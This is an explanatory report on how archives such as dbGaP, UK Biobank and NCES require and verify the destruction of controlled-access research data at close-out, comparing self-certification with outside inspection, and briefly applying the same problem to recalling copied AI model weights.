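# Destroying data when controlled access ends, and recalling copied model weights

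## What must be destroyed, and why nobody can see that it was

Under controlled access, a data holder, often a public archive, releases sensitive data only to applicants whom it has approved for a stated purpose and who have signed an agreement about what they may do with the data. Researchers get data from genetic studies, school records and long-running health surveys this way. Many of the agreements require the researcher to delete every copy when the project finishes or the data holder withdraws permission, and to confirm having done so. The data holder mostly has to take the researcher's word that the copies have been deleted.

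Much of the practice comes from human genetics, where removing names protected people less than expected. *Data Management of Sensitive Human Proteomics Data* (Bandeira, Deutsch and colleagues, 2021) recounts how one research group showed that openly published totals from a genetic study could be used to tell whether a particular person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then moved genotype data from such studies to controlled access. The range of data under controlled access is still growing. In December 2025, NIH asked for comments on a proposed policy that would set which human data must be under controlled access (NIH, 2025). *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*, a summary from COSSA, an American social science association, lists health and financial information, facial images and individual clinical trial records alongside genomes.

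### Who grants access, and what the agreement binds

A data access committee usually decides whether to grant access. According to Bandeira and colleagues, it confirms that the applicant is a genuine researcher at a recognised institution and that the proposed use falls within the limits attached to the data. Some funders run central committees, while other studies each have their own. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices of data access committees*, looked at 212 committees listed in a European genome archive and found that most published only the name of a contact person. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, surveyed 35 committee members around the world. Of these, 71% said that committee service was not part of their job description,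 and 17% reported more than a hundred new requests a month. Committees staffed like this will probably spend most of their time on new applications and much less on projects that have already ended.

Researchers approved to use controlled data are bound by a contract called a data use agreement, and so are their institutions. NIH calls its version a Data Use Certification. UK Biobank, a British study that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, calls its version a Material Transfer Agreement. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires signatures from both the researcher and a signing official who can legally commit the institution, typically someone in the university's research office. The researcher must hold a permanent post at the level of a professor or senior scientist, so postdocs and graduate students cannot apply. In a September 2025 notice, NIH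 made these standards compulsory for the repositories it supports (NIH, 2025).

The two of them agree not to try to identify anyone in the data or pass the data to anyone not named in the approved request. They must protect the files to the standard NIH sets for users, which is based on a US government rulebook for sensitive but unclassified information. If something goes wrong, they have 24 hours to report it and three business days to send a written account. At close-out, the procedure that ends an approved project, they must destroy "all copies and versions" of the data, whatever the storage medium or format.

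Researchers are exempt from destroying data that law, regulation or government policy requires them to keep, but they remain responsible for the retained copy until it is destroyed. A user who fully complies may therefore still legally have the file after the project has closed.

### Expiry, revocation and withdrawal of consent

Expiry means that permission ends on a date both sides knew from the start. FaceBase (2026), a US repository for research on the face and skull, gives approved users access "for a specified period of time". NIH caps each approval at 12 months, after which the researcher must renew or close out. UK Biobank's standard agreement runs for three years. The duty to delete the data remains after an agreement's term ends, according to a UK Biobank oversight committee report (2026).

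Revocation comes earlier and usually follows a breach or a change of policy. NIH may terminate an agreement and cut off access "at any time" if it finds that the user no longer complies. That clause also mentions court injunctions, but the duty to destroy data is in a separate clause tied to close-out, so a user who loses permission presumably still has to complete the close-out procedure. Sanctions can also affect people who did nothing wrong. UK Biobank suspended a major US university's access because one of its researchers had been careless with the data.

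How far to trust a statement of destruction depends partly on whether access expired or was revoked. At expiry, the researcher has generally finished and loses little by deleting the data. A revocation may arrive halfway through a doctoral thesis, when the researcher has a strong reason to keep the data. Data holders may prefer to wait for expiry even when they have changed their minds about a method of release. UK Biobank stopped most downloads in mid-2024 and moved new projects onto its online platform. It let about 3,000 running projects keep the data they had already downloaded until their three-year terms ended, the last of them in April 2027.

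Withdrawal of consent concerns one participant's records inside a file that the researcher may otherwise keep using. Participants in UK Biobank can choose among three levels of withdrawal, from no further contact up to deletion of their data and samples. Other studies offer less, and US guidance that NIH passes on to its researchers lets them keep and analyse what they had already collected from someone who leaves a study, within the approved protocol. UK Data Service's *Withdrawing consent*, advice from a British social science archive, warns that removing an individual is likely to be impossible once researchers have anonymised and shared the data. An archive can quickly delete a row from its own master file, but not from the copies it has already sent out. Because the holders of those copies may lawfully keep the rest of the file, finding it on a disk does not show that anyone ignored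 the withdrawal.

### How one file becomes many

Suppose a genetics professor obtains approval and someone in her group downloads one data file to the laboratory's server. Each step in this example is ordinary.

The first copies come from good practice. Colorado State University's *Data Security Basics for Research 2023* (2023) tells researchers to keep three copies of any important file on two different kinds of media. So the server's contents go to a second machine overnight and to a third store somewhere else. The storage system also takes snapshots, which are records of the disk at a given moment. Staff can use them to undo an accident because they keep files that someone has since deleted.

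Then a graduate student copies the file to his laptop so he can work on a train. Duke University's *Personal Devices* guidance sheet advises research teams to avoid downloading restricted data to machines the university does not manage, but acknowledges that team members may need to use their own in certain circumstances. The laptop automatically backs up to a commercial cloud service that the student set up years ago and no longer thinks about.

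A colleague at another university is working on the same project. She has her own approval, so NIH lets the collaborators share the data securely. Her server also has two backups. The professor's group has cleaned the file, merged it with measurements from another study and saved the result under a new name. This is a derivative, something made from the controlled data that may still contain it. A search for the original file name won't find it.

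Nobody has set out to keep anything, yet there are eleven copies: the original and the merged file on the first server, two backups of each, one on the laptop, one in its cloud backup, and three at the second university. Snapshots would add more.

Some copies end up in public. Journals commonly require authors to publish their analysis code, and UK Biobank reports that researchers who post code on sites such as GitHub sometimes post participant data with it. Other people can then copy the data, and UK Biobank may not know who they are.

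When the project closes, the two signatories are responsible for all of this. The professor may not know the backup schedule. The signing official works in an administrative office and has probably never seen the server. The student who knows about the cloud backup may have graduated. NIH addresses part of the problem by requiring close-out before a lead researcher moves to a new institution, but students and postdocs change jobs much more often than professors do.

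### The argument from the incomplete list

A destruction certificate lists the places where the signer says data was destroyed, such as a server wiped on a given date or a shredded disk. At best, it proves that every place on the list is clean. The agreement requires every copy to be destroyed, so the certificate shows compliance only if the list includes every place where a copy exists. The certificate provides no evidence that the list is complete, because the person who signs it also drew up the list.

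A library that gets its book back knows that the borrower no longer has it. A data holder can't be sure of this with a file, even if the user returns it or deletes it in front of a witness, because the user could have made another copy without changing the original. The data holder's records show the download but not what happens afterwards on other people's machines, so they won't show a copy left on a forgotten disk.

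A certificate can therefore be false without anyone lying. The professor in the example could delete every copy she knows about, sign in good faith and still leave three or four behind. The archive could not tell her certificate from one signed by a group that had deleted every copy or a group that had secretly kept the file.

For the same reason, a clean record is little comfort, since we would expect few known breaches whether nearly everyone complied or many did not. Shabani and colleagues found in 2015 that people had reported only a few violations of access agreements, mostly by researchers who published before an embargo had lifted. Those papers were public, but nobody can see a retained copy until somebody moves it. Shabani and colleagues doubted that effective oversight was feasible, given the distance between data producers and users.

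Automated searches can catch some stray copies. UK Biobank searches GitHub, GitLab, Gitee, Hugging Face and Zenodo every day, where researchers publish code, data or models, and checks newly public work within 24 hours. This counts as verification because a check by someone else could expose a false statement. However, it can only find copies on public sites, not those on private disks.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that trust-based review before access is not enough and that oversight must continue across the life of the data, with audit logs tied to institutional accountability. They are right that review is not enough, but whether audit logs help depends on who holds them. A data holder can read the logs on a platform it runs, but once a user has downloaded the file, the useful logs belong to the user. British policy has moved towards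 preventing downloads. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how publicly funded holders should grant access, and the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) welcomes its use of secure data environments, in which researchers work on data without taking them away. This limits future copies but does nothing about those that users have already downloaded.

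### Four grades of evidence

Data holders differ considerably in what they ask for when a project ends. Four grades of evidence are enough to compare their requests.

| Grade | What the data holder receives | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | A signature under a sentence such as "all copies destroyed" | A user who refuses to sign or never answers | Where the copies were, or whether any survive |
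| Itemised declaration | A list of systems, devices and people, with a date and method for each | A mismatch with what the holder already knows, such as an approved collaborator missing from the list | A place that the holder has never heard of |
| Supporting documents | Wipe logs, serial numbers, a disposal firm's receipt | A listed device that nobody wiped, or dates that do not fit | A device for which there is no paperwork |
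| Outside inspection | A report by someone who has searched the user's systems | A surviving copy on those systems, even one that the user left off the list | A copy beyond the inspector's reach, such as a disk in a drawer at home |

The bare promise and the itemised declaration are both self-certification, because the party that has to comply is the one stating that it did. Supporting documents are stronger evidence only to the extent that they come from someone else, since a user can edit a log. Of these grades, only outside inspection can reveal a storage location missing from the list.

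Suppose a data holder believes that one in five closed projects leaves a copy somewhere. If every project sends in the same signed promise, the chance that any given project left a copy is still one in five. If an inspector who would find a surviving copy half the time visits a project and finds none, the chance falls to one in nine. To bring it down to one in a hundred, the inspector would have to be able to find about 96% of surviving copies. The one-in-five figure is made up, and part of the problem is that nobody knows the true one.

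Promises have other uses. A signature makes a named person and an institution answerable, and having to sign may prompt a careful professor to ask about the backups. An itemised form does this better than a single sentence because it includes direct questions about laptops and cloud storage. But the data holder cannot observe these effects on behaviour. UK Biobank requires each institution to attest every year that it complies fully with its agreement, and describes these declarations as "a real-time mechanism" for oversight. On the scale used here, they are bare promises. The agreement also gives UK Biobank a right of audit, and in June 2026 its oversight committee recommended using that right to check deletions, choosing the cases by risk.

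AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, raise the same question. Anyone who has the weights file can run and alter the model without asking the developer. Like the archive, a developer that gives weights to approved users on revocable terms can withdraw permission quickly but can't see the copies that remain on servers and in backups and snapshots. Technical proofs of erasure can show that a particular device no longer stores a file, but the list of copies to check is still incomplete. Weights can also be a derivative of controlled data. UK Biobank sees "a reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on its participants' records into reproducing them, so a laboratory that deletes the records but keeps the model may not have destroyed the data.

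## Closing a dbGaP project

The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) is the central NIH archive of genetic and health data. Approved researchers can download its files and work on them at their own institutions. When a project ends, NIH still has the original data, and the institution has any copies the research group made. NIH relies on close-out to get rid of those copies.

### From approval to close-out

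dbGaP's user instructions set out how to renew or close out a project before its one-year approval ends. The system emails the lead investigator reminders 30 and 14 days before expiry. One project may include several datasets approved at different times, each with its own expiry date, so the reminders can pile up until a renewal resets them all to the same day. For investigators who have stopped using the data, the instructions recommend closing the project as a way to end the yearly renewals.

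To close a project, the investigator logs in and completes a series of web pages. The first three cover research progress, presentations and publications. The investigator should report any data security incidents on the fourth. The fifth has tick-boxes for the reason for closing. The last page sets out the duty to destroy the data and has a box marked "I Agree".

On that last page, the investigator and the other approved users "agree to destroy" the data, which is an odd promise to make when the project is supposed to be over. NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing that justifies the forms to the White House budget office, uses the past tense: the investigator attests that the data "have been deleted". NIH is replacing its access system and plans to run the old and new versions side by side for six months. If the new form uses the past tense, that will be a small improvement, because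 someone who hasn't yet deleted the data will no longer be able to tick the statement honestly.

The form then goes to the signing official, who must confirm that the data are gone and make sure that anything the institution keeps is encrypted, properly stored and deleted at the right time. The project ends when the data access committee approves the close-out.

NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2019) describes close-out as "the oversight mechanism" by which the signing official confirms that the data have been deleted from "the institution's computer systems, cloud storage, if applicable, and mobile devices". It estimates that reviewing the form and confirming the deletion takes the official 18 minutes.

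The 2026 filing again estimates 18 minutes for the signing official. It estimates 15 minutes for the investigator, compared with 45 to apply for data. At the hourly wage NIH assumes, the signing official's time costs about $18. Across all institutions, signing officials' time totals about 1,350 hours a year, including renewals, which is less than one full-time job. NIH based these estimates on simulations. It invited public comment in 2019 and 2025 but received none, and it invited comment again in March 2026 in *Proposed Collection; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026).

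The 18-minute estimate makes sense only if the signing official just reads the form, perhaps emails the investigator, and signs, because nobody could search a university's servers, backups and laptops in that time.

Every dbGaP application must name an IT director, a senior official who can vouch for the institution's systems. dbGaP holds the IT director and the signing official "ultimately responsible" for enforcing proper use. But the close-out form goes from the investigator to the signing official to the committee without the IT director's signature, even though the IT director is the person most likely to know where the copies are.

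NIH receives a progress report, a list of publications, a report of any incidents, the reason for closing and a statement about destruction that two people have agreed to. dbGaP's instructions don't mention a list of machines, a wipe log or a disposal receipt. This is a bare promise on the scale in the previous section. A conscientious signing official might check and find a surviving copy, but NIH can't tell whether anyone at the university checked.

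The new system also lets a collaborator at another university join the lead investigator's application. Until now, the collaborator had to file a separate request. The change saves duplicate paperwork, but both universities will still hold copies of the data, and a signing official can realistically answer only for the copies at their own university.

### Missed deadlines and moves

NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* lists "Approved Expired" as the status of a request whose year has run out without a renewal or close-out. If the investigator has still filed nothing 42 days after the project's expiry date, dbGaP suspends the account. The investigator can still log in and read everything in the account but can't request or download data. Overdue annual reports are the most common reason for suspension. NIH may also end the investigator's access to other datasets and temporarily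 bar the whole team, including collaborators, from new requests.

These sanctions matter to people who want more data from NIH. A professor who has retired or changed fields loses little by ignoring the emails. The files then stay where they are, and NIH doesn't get even a signed statement that someone has deleted them. But NIH knows which projects have lapsed, so it can follow up with their institutions.

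NIH requires investigators who are moving to another institution to close out their project first and apply again from the new one. Read literally, this means destroying the data and later downloading the same data again. dbGaP's reason is that the old university's signing official and IT director are responsible for how people there use the data, and they have no authority over a server elsewhere. If a colleague will continue the work at the old university, the investigator can transfer the project instead. In the new system, the signing official can make the transfer alone, which will help when the investigator has already left.

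NIH would have trouble noticing an investigator who took a copy of the data to a new institution. According to the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025), NIH attached no identifier to track users and recorded only the lead investigator's name, institution and research statement. NIH's incident records include a researcher who moved and then downloaded data at the new institution without a new request, but that download went through NIH's own system, which a copy on a portable drive would bypass.

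### What must go and what may stay

Under term 13 of the Data Use Certification, which NIH last updated in January 2025, the institution and its approved users agree to destroy "all copies, versions, and Data Derivatives" of the data on local servers and hardware at close-out. If they used cloud computing, they must also delete the data and any cloud images (saved copies of a whole virtual machine) from the provider's storage, virtual and physical machines, and databases.

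A Data Derivative is data derived from a controlled-access dataset. The certification gives imputed datasets and single nucleotide polymorphisms as examples. In an imputed dataset, software has filled in genetic variants that the laboratory did not measure, using patterns in other people's genomes. Single nucleotide polymorphisms are single-letter differences between genomes, which many studies use in place of the full sequence. NIH can designate other data as derivatives, and a separate rule covers trained models.

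The definition sets no lower limit on what counts as derived data. Read literally, it covers even a table of averages in a published paper, yet the same agreement strongly encourages researchers to publish. Researchers clearly have to destroy a participant's imputed genome and can clearly keep the published table. The investigator has to decide what to do with files that fall between these cases, such as the full statistical results for each variant or a list of the participants the group excluded.

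Term 13 lets the institution keep encrypted copies of "the minimum data necessary" to comply with its own retention policy, the law, a journal's policies or expectations of transparency about published results. The copies must stay at the institution. The investigator may use them only to support the project's findings, for example to validate a result that someone has questioned. A new research question requires a new request, even if the question falls within the scope of the old request. The rules on re-identification, confidentiality, sharing, security, reporting and destruction continue to apply until the institution destroys the data, and term 13 sets no date for that.

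This is more permissive than NIH's general standard for repositories, which makes no exception for an institution's own policies. Because universities write their own retention policies, a university that required staff to keep research data for ten years could apparently keep a dbGaP file for ten years after close-out.

A good reason to let researchers keep some data is that another scientist may dispute a published finding. Both sides will then want the exact data behind it, and the archive may not be able to supply them. NIH sometimes removes information from datasets, and dbGaP warns that its sequencing data change frequently. The archive probably never held the research group's own cleaned and merged file.

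However, dbGaP normally keeps the original data. Authors must cite the accession number (a catalogue number) of the version they analysed. A critic with approval could download that version, run the authors' published code and compare the results. In that case, a laboratory that kept its code but destroyed its data would have lost little more than computing time. NIH can also tell a group to transfer derivatives to a controlled-access repository before close-out, which preserves the cleaned file without leaving it at the university.

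The exemption therefore seems justified when the archive has changed or dropped the version, or when the group's file took a lot of work to make and isn't stored anywhere else. In other cases, the argument for it is weak. It also makes close-out harder to oversee, because a copy that turns up later may have been kept legitimately. Requiring investigators to state the location of each copy they keep, the reason for keeping it and the planned deletion date would take them a few minutes, and would let NIH know what remained and when to ask about it again.

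### Revocation and the duty to report

Under term 8, NIH can respond to a breach by cutting off access to all its controlled-access genomic datasets. NIH can also stop a project without a breach. Term 2 lets it end research that could harm participants, their communities or national security, "or for any reason at NIH's discretion". Term 13 lets it terminate the whole agreement on written notice.

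The duty to destroy the data still arises only at close-out, which under the certification applies to research that is "completed and/or discontinued". That wording should cover a project that NIH has terminated, but close-out then depends on the cooperation of someone who has just lost access.

NIH has no technical way to disable a file that someone has already downloaded. dbGaP encrypts its download packages with the project's key, but the user has that key. If the investigator resets the password, packages downloaded earlier still open with the old key. Researchers also have to decrypt the data to work on them, and the decrypted files need no key.

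NIH relies mainly on users to report what happens at their institution. Users must report security breaches, accidental releases and any other violation of the agreement within 24 hours. The same deadline applies if they realise that their research could seriously harm participants or national security. After a breach or violation, they must give NIH evidence that they have carried out the remedy. NIH, or another body it designates, may investigate, and users agree to support the investigation and supply information as far as the law allows. This is weaker than the right to enter and inspect in some education data licences.

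The 24 hours run from the moment someone identifies the incident. A backup that everyone has forgotten will never start the clock.

### The security rules of January 2025

The January 2025 rules require users' systems to meet NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or an international equivalent. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025), a notice from a university research institute in North Carolina, describes the standard as having 110 "complex controls". It announced a temporary pause in access to dbGaP and similar archives while the institution brought its systems up to standard.

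The new rules do not add a check on destruction. *Modification of Original dbGaP Authorized Access Forms* (Currie, 2025) gives the exact wording NIH planned to put on its forms, and neither of the two attestations mentions deletion. The investigator ticks a box to attest that the data "will be secured" to the standard. The signing official ticks another on behalf of all the institution's systems and cloud providers, at both application and renewal.

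NIH's security guidance covers how to destroy copies, and at close-out investigators attest that they have followed it. However, the University of Pennsylvania's guide for its researchers, *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*, reports that NIH is "not currently planning to actively audit compliance". An institution that does not meet the requirements can submit a plan for meeting them.

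The rules could still help indirectly. A university that has to secure every machine holding dbGaP data has a reason to keep the data on one well-run server instead of on laptops. At close-out, there would then be fewer machines to remove data from, and someone might know where they all were.

### Thirty-eight incidents

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* lists 38 cases between 2007 and 1 July 2018. By that date NIH had approved 42,292 requests, or about 1,100 for every known case. None of the 38 involved someone keeping data after a close-out.

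These incidents came to light in ways that would rarely have exposed a retained copy. One researcher put controlled data on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them, and told NIH within 24 hours of learning about it. A trainee's question to NIH about how to acknowledge a dataset revealed a conference abstract submitted before the embargo ended. An institution noticed that it had sent NIH data from a participant who had withdrawn from the study. NIH found one problem by auditing the files it distributes. Several other cases involved published papers or conference talks. None of the entries describes NIH examining a user's computers.

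About a third of the incidents began with errors at NIH. A software bug recorded one refusal as an approval, and the researcher downloaded the data. Twice, NIH swapped the restrictions on a pair of datasets, so data reserved for non-profit research appeared open to everyone. Committees also approved requests by mistake.

NIH did get practice in recalling files, because it and the institutions that submit data made errors. According to the table, people destroyed what they had received in 23 of the 38 cases; the usual wording is "requested, and confirmed". The largest recall involved 64 approved users, after an investigator submitted data from 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing. Another involved 49 users who had downloaded the withdrawn participant's data. In both cases the users also had to destroy their analyses, and NIH then posted a corrected dataset.

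These recalls are the closest thing in the record to a test of whether NIH can get a file back, and according to the table they worked. But the table does not show how NIH confirmed the destruction. With 64 users, it probably wrote to each of them and collected the replies. The users also had less reason than usual to keep the old file because they could download a corrected one, which someone whose access NIH has permanently revoked cannot do.

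In eight cases, NIH suspended a user for one to six months, and the table records no destruction of data. Six of the eight had done research outside their approved request, and most of those were suspended for three months. A suspended user can't download more data, but the earlier downloads are still on the server, and NIH had no way to see whether anyone was using them. The table often mentions deletion elsewhere, so NIH probably didn't ask for it in these cases, though the brief summaries may have left it out.

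### What the auditors found

*Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019) is an audit of how NIH gives foreign researchers access to genomic data, conducted by the Inspector General of its parent department, Health and Human Services. The auditors reported that NIH had followed its policy in approving all 20 of the foreign requests they sampled. But NIH did not verify that foreign investigators had completed security training or that their institutions had security plans. When the auditors asked whether the user agreements were binding in foreign courts, NIH officials replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever used an agreement in a foreign court against a researcher who had misused data.

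NIH agreed in principle that training and security plans should be compulsory but declined to add checks that foreign researchers had them. It said that it also relies on institutional sign-off for grant applications and contracts, and that the institution then takes responsibility for following the rules. It said that applying its policies directly to different types of investigator would be "inefficient and burdensome". It added that the fears about misuse were mostly about people with bad intentions, whom a training course would not stop.

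NIH is right about training, but the same objection applies to its own forms, since anyone who means to keep the data can also tick a box. Its argument about institutions is stronger. An American university may depend on NIH for much of its research funding and could lose far more than dbGaP access if it were caught making a false statement, so its signing official has reason to take the statement seriously if there is some chance of discovery. A company or foreign institute without NIH grants has much less to lose.

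In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were papers that failed to cite an NIH database, which GAO did not count as a security problem. Seven involved research outside the approved request, and another seven were security breaches such as compromised servers. GAO does not list failure to destroy data among the types of violation.

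NIH learned of the violations from researchers, from whistleblowers or from its committees, which read renewal and close-out reports. The committees check whether the research kept to its stated purpose, whether papers cite the database and whether unapproved people took part. They can judge all of this from documents, but a leftover copy of the data would not appear in a progress report.

NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported themselves and quickly fixed the problem. This is sensible because the agency depends heavily on self-reports. A researcher who finds an old dbGaP file on a backup two years after close-out should be able to report it without fearing that the report will hurt their next application.

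NIH officials told GAO that they did not proactively audit measures such as encryption, and reviewed an institution's security only when they had reason to suspect an incident. They said comprehensive reviews would be difficult because of the volume of research. GAO replied that NIH had not made full use of the reviews it already did, and recommended that it monitor compliance "proactively and comprehensively".

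GAO has since closed that recommendation as implemented, based on the repository standards NIH published in September 2025. These require logging, auditing and user identity checks, with full implementation from 25 February 2026. Better logs should help NIH establish who downloaded which file and whom to ask about it later, but closing the recommendation does not mean that anyone now checks whether data have been destroyed.

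NIH's All of Us Research Program, which aims to collect health and genetic data from at least a million people, should leave few university copies to destroy because researchers must analyse the data on the programme's cloud platform. The programme carries out random audits, and the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. This approach depends on the platform enforcing its rules. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* found that NIH had not made sure that the organisation running the data centre limited users' access as programme policy required. NIH accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations.

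### Countries of concern and the draft policy

In April 2024, NIH told its committees to refuse new requests from what the US government calls countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. NIH still considered renewals for existing projects there. According to GAO, researchers in these countries made about 7% of roughly 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year, nearly all of them from China. Committees approved around 78% of these countries' requests, which works out to about 2,600 approvals. GAO's total of 47,200 is more than ten times the 4,430 requests a year in NIH's 2026 filing, so the two figures probably count different things. None of the 40 violations involved a country of concern.

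NIH refused new applicants partly because it might otherwise have had to cut them off after approving them. In 2025 it barred access from these countries. For files that researchers in Beijing or Shanghai had already downloaded, NIH relies on their institutions to certify destruction. An institution that complies will close out the project and state that it has destroyed the data, apart from any encrypted copy it is entitled to keep. If the institution doesn't reply, NIH can suspend its account, but the bar has already made the account useless. NIH could also try to enforce the agreement in a foreign court, though nobody was known to have done so by the time of the 2019 audit.

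NIH proposed a Controlled-Access Data Policy in December 2025, citing GAO's recommendation on monitoring as one of its reasons. NIH also plans to remove duplicate requirements from the existing genomic policy. The comment period ran until 18 March 2026, and the policy was still a draft when NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) appeared in April. A final policy would change close-out only if NIH also changed term 13 or the form. If it changes neither and more kinds of data come under controlled access, more projects will close as they do now, with two people ticking boxes on the form.

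## Education statistics licences that allow inspection

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the US government's statistics agency for schools and colleges, can inspect researchers' offices itself, whereas NIH leaves universities to check their own computers. Researchers who borrow confidential NCES survey data agree that officials may visit without warning, and they can go to prison for misusing the data. NCES is part of the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), a branch of the Department of Education, and handles licences for the whole institute.

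The data describe individual students, families and schools, and can include medical, financial and criminal records. NCES also publishes altered versions of its surveys that anyone can use, so applicants must explain why the public version isn't enough.

### What researchers sign

Under NCES's *Licensing Procedures*, a chapter of its user manual, NCES lends researchers data for up to five years, and they can ask for up to five more. A senior official signs for the institution alongside the lead researcher, who must be at least a postdoc. There must also be a security officer, who can be the lead researcher. Normally no more than seven people may use the data. NCES doesn't let the data leave the United States, because the government can't enforce federal law abroad. NIH does let foreign institutions download its data.

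Every user also swears an affidavit in front of a notary. Under the April 2023 forms in NCES's *IES Data Security Application ICR Application Documents*, users swear to use identifiable information only for the approved research, to publish nothing that could identify a person or school, and to keep individual records away from unauthorised people. They don't swear to delete anything. The duty to delete is in the licence, which the senior official and the lead researcher sign but other users, such as graduate students, do not.

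The security plan probably does more to prevent leftover copies. The lead researcher names one room, and the data must stay there on a desktop computer with no network connection. NCES bans laptops, servers, external drives and memory sticks, and the researcher ticks a box promising to make no routine backups. The data arrive by certified mail on an encrypted disc, and the researcher has to email NCES for the passphrase.

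The professor in the earlier example ended up with eleven copies by following ordinary good practice. A group that followed an NCES security plan would have one disc, one desktop and perhaps some printouts. Some of the rules look dated, such as the limit of eight characters on passwords, but they leave far fewer places to clean at the end. The drawback is that researchers have to do all their work in one locked room. Many genomics groups couldn't work this way because their files are too big for an office desktop.

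### Returning the disc

To close a licence, the lead researcher files a request online and posts the original disc back with a signed form, using a tracked service. On the form, the researcher lists the databases and confirms having wiped the computer and destroyed all backups and printouts. A second witness also signs. NCES won't close the licence until it has both the disc and the form.

A returned disc doesn't show whether someone copied it, but NCES can see from its own records when a loan has expired and the disc hasn't come back, and can then follow up. It also knows from the security plan which room and which computer held the data. This makes the form more useful than NIH's tick-box, although the form lists databases and not the places where copies were held. The witness requirement adds less assurance because NCES's procedures don't specify who the witness must be, so a colleague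 from the same laboratory would presumably be acceptable.

The instructions differ slightly on the order of steps. In the manual's checklist, the researcher destroys the copies and then posts the disc and form. In NCES's web page *Submitting a License Amendment*, the researcher posts everything, receives an approval email and "lastly" purges the computers. A researcher who followed the web page's order would certify that the computers had been wiped before wiping them.

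The licence's terms on returning or destroying data are stricter than those in dbGaP's agreement. The duty applies when the research is finished or the licence terminates, whichever comes first, so it plainly covers revocation. It extends to merged and derived data, with no exception for copies kept under an institution's own retention policy. An inspector who found a copy after close-out would therefore know that it shouldn't be there, whereas a copy found at a dbGaP site might be a lawful encrypted one. The drawback is that a researcher whose findings were challenged after close-out would have to borrow the data again to defend them.

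### What an inspector looks at

The licence lets IES representatives make "unannounced and unscheduled inspections" of the institution's facilities, including any computer centre connected with the work. NCES tells prospective applicants that it "will likely conduct" one. The fullest accounts of an inspection are old and come from NCES's *Restricted-Use Data Procedures Manual* (2007) and two IES pages that a university library archived in 2009.

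The inspector first checks that the project has its licence on file and that everyone who uses the data has an affidavit. The inspector then asks who can enter the room, whether anyone has used the data elsewhere, and what digital or printed copies people have made, and may ask to see draft papers. The inspector also tours the computer facilities, according to IES. An organisation called HLA represented IES on these visits in 2009.

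Much of the inspection is an interview. The IES guideline doesn't mention searching the computer's disk for leftover files, though it says inspectors may ask further questions suited to the particular licence. The stated aim is to bring licensees into compliance through "advice and assistance", and inspectors help fix problems on the spot where they can.

Inspectors on a visit like this should find an unlocked room, a network cable plugged into the computer or a research assistant without an affidavit. They might find a copy on a laptop if the laptop was on the desk. They would almost certainly miss a memory stick at a researcher's home, because the right of inspection covers only the institution's facilities. They would also miss a file in a private cloud account unless somebody mentioned it.

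The inspector can ask about such copies, and people may find it harder to lie to an official in person than to tick a box. A licence can also have up to seven users, so another user could contradict a false answer. The inspection still depends partly on what people tell the inspector.

Inspection during the project may be more useful than inspection at the end. The rules permit so few copies that any extra machine is easy to notice, and an inspector who finds the data only in the locations given in the plan has some evidence that the close-out form will be complete. At a dbGaP site with servers, snapshots and backups, an inspector would struggle to tell an unauthorised copy from normal storage.

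### Common violations and missing results

The 2007 manual lists the eleven "most common violations". Some are trivial, such as a computer that doesn't lock itself within five minutes or a disc without its warning label. Three involve using the data away from the licensed site or letting the data or a copy leave it. In another two, researchers ended a project without returning the data, or without destroying all the subsets they had made and telling IES.

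NIH's and GAO's accounts of dbGaP violations include no case of someone keeping data after close-out. Geneticists probably forget to destroy data just as some education researchers do, so NCES can probably detect failures that NIH can't. However, NCES could notice a missing disc without an inspection, and some of the subset violations may have been only a failure to send the notice. NCES gives no counts and doesn't explain how it discovered any of the violations, so its list is weak evidence that inspectors find retained copies.

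NCES's table of contents for the current manual still lists a section on common violations, but there seem to be no public figures for how many sites inspectors visit or how often they find a surviving copy. If such figures exist, they are most likely in the annual reports to the White House budget office described in NCES's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) Report to OMB*. These reports cover licensing, and NCES has posted the ones for 2018, 2019 and 2020.

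The National Science Foundation's statistics centre, NCSES, has a similar licence with its own close-out procedure and on-site inspections. If both agencies published yearly counts of inspections and breaches, outsiders could at least compare the two.

### What the penalties cover

Under the 2007 procedure, IES was to send a warning letter for a breach that hadn't exposed anyone's data. It had 30 working days after the visit to send the letter, and the institution had 20 working days to explain how it had corrected the breach. A forgotten copy of the data on the project computer would probably have led to a warning letter.

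IES can also revoke the licence. Under the 2023 text, the institution has 30 days to argue against revocation, and IES then has 45 days to decide, which it can extend. A researcher who expects to lose could copy the data during that time. The 2007 manual allowed IES to take possession of the data while a revocation was pending, at least when an outsider had demanded them, but the 2023 licence has no such clause.

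The criminal penalties are up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, but they cover less than the licence does. The Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, which NCES reprints in the older manual, makes it a felony to use identifiable information for something other than research, statistics or evaluation, or to publish it in a way that identifies someone. The licence cites another clause of the same law, which applies to people who have sworn to respect these limits and then knowingly publish or pass on identifiable information. This is probably why NCES requires affidavits.

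None of these offences, read literally, covers keeping a file. A professor who kept the data and never opened them would be breaking the licence but probably not this law. The same may be true of one who used the old file for a second, unapproved study of schools, since that would still be research. Prosecutors might use the general federal law against knowingly false statements to the government, but that law could also apply to a false NIH form. The licence's special criminal penalties mainly protect the people in the data from exposure.

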